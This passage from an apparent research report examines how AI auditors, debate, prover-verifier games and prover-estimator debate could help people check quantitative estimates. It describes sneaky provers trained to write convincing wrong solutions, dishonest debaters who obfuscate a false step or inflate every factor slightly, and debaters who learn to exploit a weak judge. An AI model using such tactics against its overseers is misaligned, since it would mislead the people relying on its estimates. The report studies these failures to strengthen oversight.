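| 2 | The panels on one roof produce 0.6 kilowatts on average over the year | The panels on one roof produce up to 5 kilowatts |
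| 3 | 20,000 × 0.6 = 12,000 kilowatts | 20,000 × 5 = 100,000 kilowatts |
| 4 | The town uses 30,000 kilowatts on average | The town uses 30,000 kilowatts on average |
| 5 | In a year, the panels would produce about 40% as much electricity as the town uses | In a year, the panels would produce about 3.3 times as much electricity as the town uses |

The arithmetic is right and the units match in both versions. Step 2 can also be true in both, because the same panels can produce 5 kilowatts in strong sun and average 0.6 kilowatts once nights and winter are included. The flawed twin misapplies a bound by treating the maximum output as if the panels produced it all year.

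The auditor would read the two versions in separate conversations, with the same neutral question about whether the conclusion follows. Its answer to the flawed twin would get four separate scores:

- **Verdict:** the argument is flawed.
- **Location:** the mistake is in using the 5 kilowatts from step 2 to reach the yearly total in step 5.
- **Reason:** 5 kilowatts is a maximum, and a yearly total requires an average.
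- **Effect:** the result is too high by log₁₀(100,000 ÷ 12,000), or about 0.9 orders of magnitude, so the panels would produce less than the town uses, not more.

The twin doesn't give the average output, so the auditor has to know roughly how much solar panels produce to estimate the mistake's effect. An estimate within 0.5 orders of magnitude could count as correct. Scoring this estimate separately would distinguish auditors that only recognise the mistake from those that can also judge its importance. The models GiveWell used were much worse at judging importance.

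A pair would count as solved only if the auditor accepted the sound version and rejected the flawed one. An auditor that flags everything would solve no pairs, and one that tosses a coin for each version would solve about a quarter. With 40 pairs, the chance of solving at least half by tossing a coin is less than one in a thousand. Requiring the auditor to also identify where the flaw is and why it is wrong would make guessing even less likely to succeed.

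The pairs also help identify vague objections. "Some roofs face north" might be a reasonable comment, but it applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't show that the auditor found the planted flaw.

An auditor could still learn a shortcut, such as flagging any argument that contains "up to". To prevent this, some sound items should use the maximum correctly. For example, one could argue that the panels produce up to 100,000 kilowatts, so the local grid must be able to handle about that much to take all their output. Another version of the flawed twin could add a sentence elsewhere in the text that gives the 0.6-kilowatt average. Comparing detection rates with and without that sentence would show how much an auditor relies on contradictions, which the tests on whole papers left unclear.

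Experts would need to check the sound versions too. Suppose step 5 said that the panels could "supply 40% of the town's electricity". An auditor could reasonably object that, without storage, some of that electricity might go to waste at noon in summer, when the panels might produce more than the town can use. The wording in the table avoids this problem by comparing yearly totals. If a model raises an objection that isn't in the key, experts should decide whether it is valid without knowing which model raised it. The test could then report precision before and after their review.

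The flaws can include real mistakes, and the physics re-grading found some that would make good items. For example, all four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts at a problem about an exploding projectile applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. That rule describes the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times.

### How close do published tests come?

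No published test seems to combine all these features. In the benchmark of Fermi problems by Epstein and colleagues, each item is a question with a power of ten as its answer, so the model has no argument to check. Fortuna and Bertalanič did ask models to evaluate their teammates' reasoning and warned them that it might be wrong. But the models gave their own estimate first and then at most four lines of reasoning, and the study scored the estimates, not the criticism.

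*Auditing AI peer reviewers* and Panda's benchmark come closer because both include unaltered versions. But most of their numerical errors contradict other figures in the text, and neither test requires a model to say how much an error changes the conclusion.

Dycke and Gurevych's comparison of broken reasoning with harmless edits is close to using a twin, but it doesn't show which flaws a reviewer identified. Yang and Wang had models solve beam problems rather than check somebody else's solutions.

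## How could this skill help people oversee quantitative research?

AI systems now do more research than people can check line by line. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by the company's own estimate, OpenAI's agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. It adds that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

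Errors in quantitative research can spread quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. A program can check every line of a proof once somebody has written it in a formal language, but it can't do the same for a rough estimate. People and other models have to check the estimate, because its conclusion depends on whether the factors describe the world correctly.

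### One estimate, three ways to check it

Suppose an AI agent is planning a vaccination campaign for a city of 3 million people and argues that it will take 30 days:

500 nurses × 200 injections per nurse per day = 100,000 injections per day

3,000,000 injections ÷ 100,000 injections per day = 30 days

The agent took the 200 from a clinic's log, where it is the number of injections per nurse on the busiest day. The average was 60. At the average rate, 500 nurses give 30,000 injections a day and the campaign takes 100 days. The agent misapplied a bound by using a maximum as an average. A city official with no medical training now has to decide whether to rely on the plan.

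The simplest form of help is a critique, in which a second model lists the estimate's errors for the official. A good critique would identify the 200 as the busiest day's figure and quote the line of the log that shows this. The model has to find the flaw without being told where to look, and explain it so that a non-expert can confirm it. If it also lists five harmless simplifications, the official has to check those too.

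In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides which is right. In the vaccination example, one model would defend the 30-day figure and the other would attack the factor it considers weakest, until their disagreement was small enough for the official to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a computer program. The dispute might narrow to which version of a software library the company uses, which the judge could check without understanding the rest of the code. The vaccination debate would narrow to whether 200 is an average, which the official could check in the log. The attacking model needs to recognize which factor matters. If it disputes the number of nurses and the city really does have 500, it will lose the debate even though the plan is wrong.

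In a prover-verifier game, a strong model, the prover, has to write its estimate so that a weaker model, the verifier, can check it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues that used this method on school mathematics. One prover learned to write correct solutions, a "sneaky" one learned to write convincing wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. The training made solutions easier to check but slightly less accurate than training for correctness alone.

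For the vaccination plan, such training might lead the prover to write "200 injections per nurse per day (maximum, from the clinic log)". A weak checker could then see that dividing by a maximum rate gives a minimum time. This requires less knowledge from the auditor than a critique does. But the training needs many problems with known answers, which are easier to find for school mathematics than for rough estimates. A sneaky prover could also write "average" next to the 200, and only someone who opened the log would notice.

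### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Whichever method the official uses, the auditor has to identify the flaw. Most experiments on oversight have measured only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Recchia's team built *FindTheFlaws*, published in March 2025, to measure whether the judge also finds the flaw. It has five datasets of long solutions and arguments, in which experts either confirmed that the text was sound or recorded what was wrong with it. Four of them cover theorem-based problems (in mathematics, physics, engineering and finance), graduate-level science, medicine and programming. The fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar.

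Five models gave verdicts and described the errors they found. One of the five, a Claude model, then judged whether each description matched the experts'. Recchia and colleagues also had human experts do the same task for some of the material.

| Material | Best model: right verdict | Best model: named the flaw | Human expert: right verdict | Human expert: named the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
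| Theorem-based problems | 88% | 75% | not measured | not measured |
| Graduate-level science | 76% | 65% | not measured | not measured |
| Medical questions | 84% | 66% | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 90% | 61% | 92% | 60% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 89% | 82% | 90% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 91% | 82% | 91% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban, by sentence | 84% | 72% | 92% | 87% |

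The questions were chosen to be hard, and the medical experts often disagreed with each other about the right answer, so their low scores don't mean that doctors reason badly.

The theorem-based problems are the closest to rough estimates, and they resemble the sound and flawed twins proposed in the previous section, since each of the 95 problems has a correct solution and a corrupted copy. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. It rejected 94 of the 95 corrupted solutions but identified the experts' error in only 71, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were for a different reason. Disagreement about which step counts as the first error may explain some of these cases, but probably only a small part of the gap, because a model given both versions side by side matched the experts 93% of the time. o3-mini also rejected 22 of the 95 correct solutions.

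These models are nearly two years old, and current ones would probably score much higher. But accurate verdicts wouldn't guarantee correct explanations. GPT-4o's verdicts on graduate-level science were nearly as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (70% against 75%), yet it identified the flaw much less often (41% against 65%).

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the verdict is right. Suppose an auditor correctly rejects the vaccination plan, but on the grounds that some residents will refuse the vaccine. Some will, but refusals would shorten the campaign, so an official who adjusted the plan for them would become even more confident that 30 days is enough. Recchia and colleagues argue more generally that a method that produces right verdicts for wrong reasons may stop working on harder problems, and that researchers who count only verdicts would have no warning.

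Errors were hardest to find in arguments whose conclusions were correct. One test used arguments that gave the right verdict on a computer program but justified it badly. o3-mini identified the experts' objection in 24% of them, and a human programmer did so in 26%. These rates were low partly because the programmers often disagreed about what was wrong. Still, a similar effect seems likely with rough estimates. Readers who see roughly the answer they expected have less reason to examine the factors, even though two of them may be badly wrong in opposite directions.

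### Do critiques and debates help human judges?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts than people who didn't, and spent about the same amount of time. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, though people also found more major and critical ones. This classic result is encouraging, but judging a summary takes no specialist knowledge, so it doesn't show that a critique would help the official assess an estimate.

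No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tests critique or debate with human judges on calculations or estimates. The closest evidence is on questions of fact. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

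Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started low because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better with weighted voting, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy was 51.3% before the questioning and 48.8% after, so hearing both sides was more useful than hearing one. However, the experimenters told the single model which statement to defend, whether or not it was true. An official would more likely ask a model what it thinks, and a good model would usually be right.

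Openly consulting a modern frontier model is a harder baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with various kinds of help from a model, and the help gave them no overall advantage. It also notes that no published test with human judges had shown an oversight method to be better than openly consulting such a model. The debate experiment doesn't show this either, because its single adviser had to argue for an assigned side.

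Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate before the debate than the people were after it. This comparison is unfair to the people, because the experimenters didn't give the models false beliefs to start with in these runs. It still suggests that making a non-expert the final judge can lower accuracy.

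Carro and colleagues also cite two other results from 2026 relevant to estimates. In one, training models to debate before a judge that was a weaker model improved their accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both debaters have the same mistaken idea of how many injections a nurse gives in a day, neither will point out the error to the judge.

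### When nobody can point to the faulty step

Debate also has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a claim into steps so that the opponent knows something is wrong but can't find it. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that are all hard to check, and one is false. An opponent who can only pick a step at random will challenge a sound one 99 times out of 100, and the judge will then side with the dishonest debater. Telling judges to distrust long arguments wouldn't solve this, because an honest argument with 100 sound steps looks the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose in early debate experiments without anyone setting out to create it.

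Rough estimates are short, which might make them seem safe. Most of the Fermi problems described at the beginning have only two sub-questions, and even a ten-step estimate fits on one page. An earlier debate method avoids obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. That is reasonable for ten lines of multiplication, though it would be very laborious for a large computer program.

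But a short estimate can be badly wrong without any clearly faulty step. Suppose its writer wants a high answer and makes each of ten factors 1.6 times too large. The product is then 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, times too large. If the errors were the same size but in random directions, the product would typically be off by a factor of only about 4. An error of 1.6 is normal for one factor in a rough estimate, so an opponent who attacks any single factor will look pedantic and lose. To catch the problem, an auditor needs either independent values for most of the factors, to see that the errors are all in the same direction, or a second estimate of the answer by a different method. For example, the official could compare the vaccination plan with how long the last campaign took.

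A short line can also hide a lot of work. "The average was 60" may summarise thousands of log entries, and somebody may have left out the quiet days. The estimate avoids obfuscation only if its inputs are also easy to check.

Prover-estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, removes the need to find the faulty step. It works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
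2. The estimator says how probable it thinks each of them is.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

The estimator wins if the prover can't find a wrong probability. In the example with ten inflated factors, the prover would claim that each factor is at least as large as stated. The estimator could give each claim a probability of, say, 30%, without saying which ones are false. The prover would then have to show that one of those probabilities is too low. The estimator can therefore use a vague suspicion about the whole argument against the prover, though the same suspicion was useless to the opponent in an ordinary debate.

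Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while doing a comparable amount of computing. But the method also rejects some true conclusions. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the probability of the main one. They consider this a natural requirement, since people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

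Order-of-magnitude arguments with a wide margin should often satisfy a requirement of this kind. "The campaign will take more than a month" is true as long as nurses average fewer than about 190 injections a day, so the conclusion holds even if the figure of 60 is far off. By contrast, "The campaign will be over within 105 days" is false if the average is 57. This narrower claim may be true, but a judge with only rough figures can't tell, so it is reasonable to reject the argument for it.

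These results are theorems about idealised debaters, and nobody seems to have tried the method on people judging estimates. The work also shows that conditions are hard to state correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (how likely a claim is given others) instead of the probability of each claim on its own, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

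### What a flag is worth

When a model audits every argument, people have to decide what to do with the many flags it raises. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, and that the model catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound ones. It then raises 80 + 90 = 170 flags, of which 47% are correct, and 20 of the 830 arguments it passes are flawed.

This is already useful, because a person can read 170 arguments closely instead of 1,000, and the share of flawed arguments among the unread ones falls from 10% to 2.4%. But the person will also make mistakes. If they judge nine flags in ten correctly, they will dismiss 8 of the 80 real flaws and make unneeded corrections to 9 sound arguments. Together with the 20 flawed arguments that were never flagged, 28 will get through.

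As the research improves and flaws become rarer, a smaller share of the auditor's flags are correct. If 10 of 1,000 arguments were flawed, only 8 of its 107 flags would be correct, and many readers would soon stop taking them seriously.

If the auditor had o3-mini's rates on the theorem-based problems, and 100 arguments were again flawed, it would catch 99 of them but also flag about 208 sound ones. Roughly a third of its flags would be on flawed arguments, and only about a quarter would identify the actual flaw. The false-alarm figures from the tests on whole papers can't be used in this calculation because they are shares of flags, not of sound arguments.

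Adding a second auditor with the same rates helps only if it misses different errors from the first.

| Arrangement | Flawed arguments flagged, of 100 | Sound arguments flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right | Flawed arguments passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One auditor | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| Two independent auditors, where either can raise a flag | 96 | 171 | 36% | 4 |
| Two independent auditors, where both must agree | 64 | 9 | 88% | 36 |
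| Two auditors that make identical mistakes | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |

If the auditors' misses are independent, only 20% × 20% = 4% of the flaws escape both. If the misses are identical, 20% still escape and the second auditor has added nothing except cost. For cases in between, the share that escapes both is

0.04 + 0.16 × r,

where r is the correlation between the auditors' misses. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 12% of the flaws.

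The right value of r probably depends on the kind of flaw. Two of the systems that reviewed astrophysics papers missed numerical errors almost independently, and most of those errors contradicted another figure in the paper. But when models estimated quantities from their own knowledge, they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Adding a second model therefore helps find contradictions but does little to find factors of the wrong size.

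### Dividing the work

Language models are good enough to use now for checking units, arithmetic and consistency in every argument, with ordinary software doing the calculations. These checks take little compute, models do them well when the text contains the figures to compare, and a person can confirm a flag in a minute or two. It makes sense to run two different models and look at anything either one flags.

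A model can also usefully list the conditions of each bound, as long as a person reads the list. For the vaccination plan, the list might include that 200 is a maximum, that it comes from a single clinic, and that the nurses there had a steady queue of patients. The official doesn't need to know anything about vaccination to ask whether these things will be true of the whole campaign. But the model may leave out the condition that matters. Asking it a narrow question about each number ("Is this an average, a maximum or a minimum?") should reduce that risk, because models have done better on narrow questions than on judging a whole calculation.

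Whether a condition holds in a particular case often depends on facts that aren't in the text, so somebody has to find them. A model can do this if it has access to the clinic's log, but often neither a model nor an outside expert has such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluation group had found most informative. A model auditing the published version can check whether the remaining argument is consistent, but not whether the missing evidence supports it.

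People, rather than models, should also decide how much a flaw matters. In GiveWell's experience, models found useful criticisms but were poor at judging how large an effect they had. A flaw's importance depends partly on how the conclusion will be used. A campaign that takes 100 days instead of 30 may be acceptable against a slow disease but disastrous against a fast one.

Finally, a person should read a random sample of the arguments that the model passed, since nobody would otherwise see the flaws it missed. In the example with 20 flawed arguments among 830, a sample of 100 has more than a 90% chance of including at least one. The reader must be able to recognise the flaw, so it is worth having an expert do this.

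There is a good case for giving models a larger role than this. Human checking is slow, and AI research is growing quickly. In *FindTheFlaws*, the best models of early 2025 identified flaws about as often as a single expert on several kinds of material, and much more often in medicine and law. By July 2026, a model could find 99% of the errors planted in policy papers. If a model judges a certain kind of flaw more accurately than the people who review its flags, their corrections will make the results worse on average. A laboratory could test this by regularly planting flaws in its own arguments, and could hand over each type of check once the model's record is better than its staff's.

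When comparing a model with a person, it also matters whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose the model misses 20% of flaws, the person misses 40%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 8%. Replacing the person with a second copy of the model that makes all the same mistakes would raise that to 20%. So a person can be worth keeping even when the model is more accurate, provided the person checks independently. One way to encourage independence is to have people read the estimate and write down their doubts before they see the model's flags.
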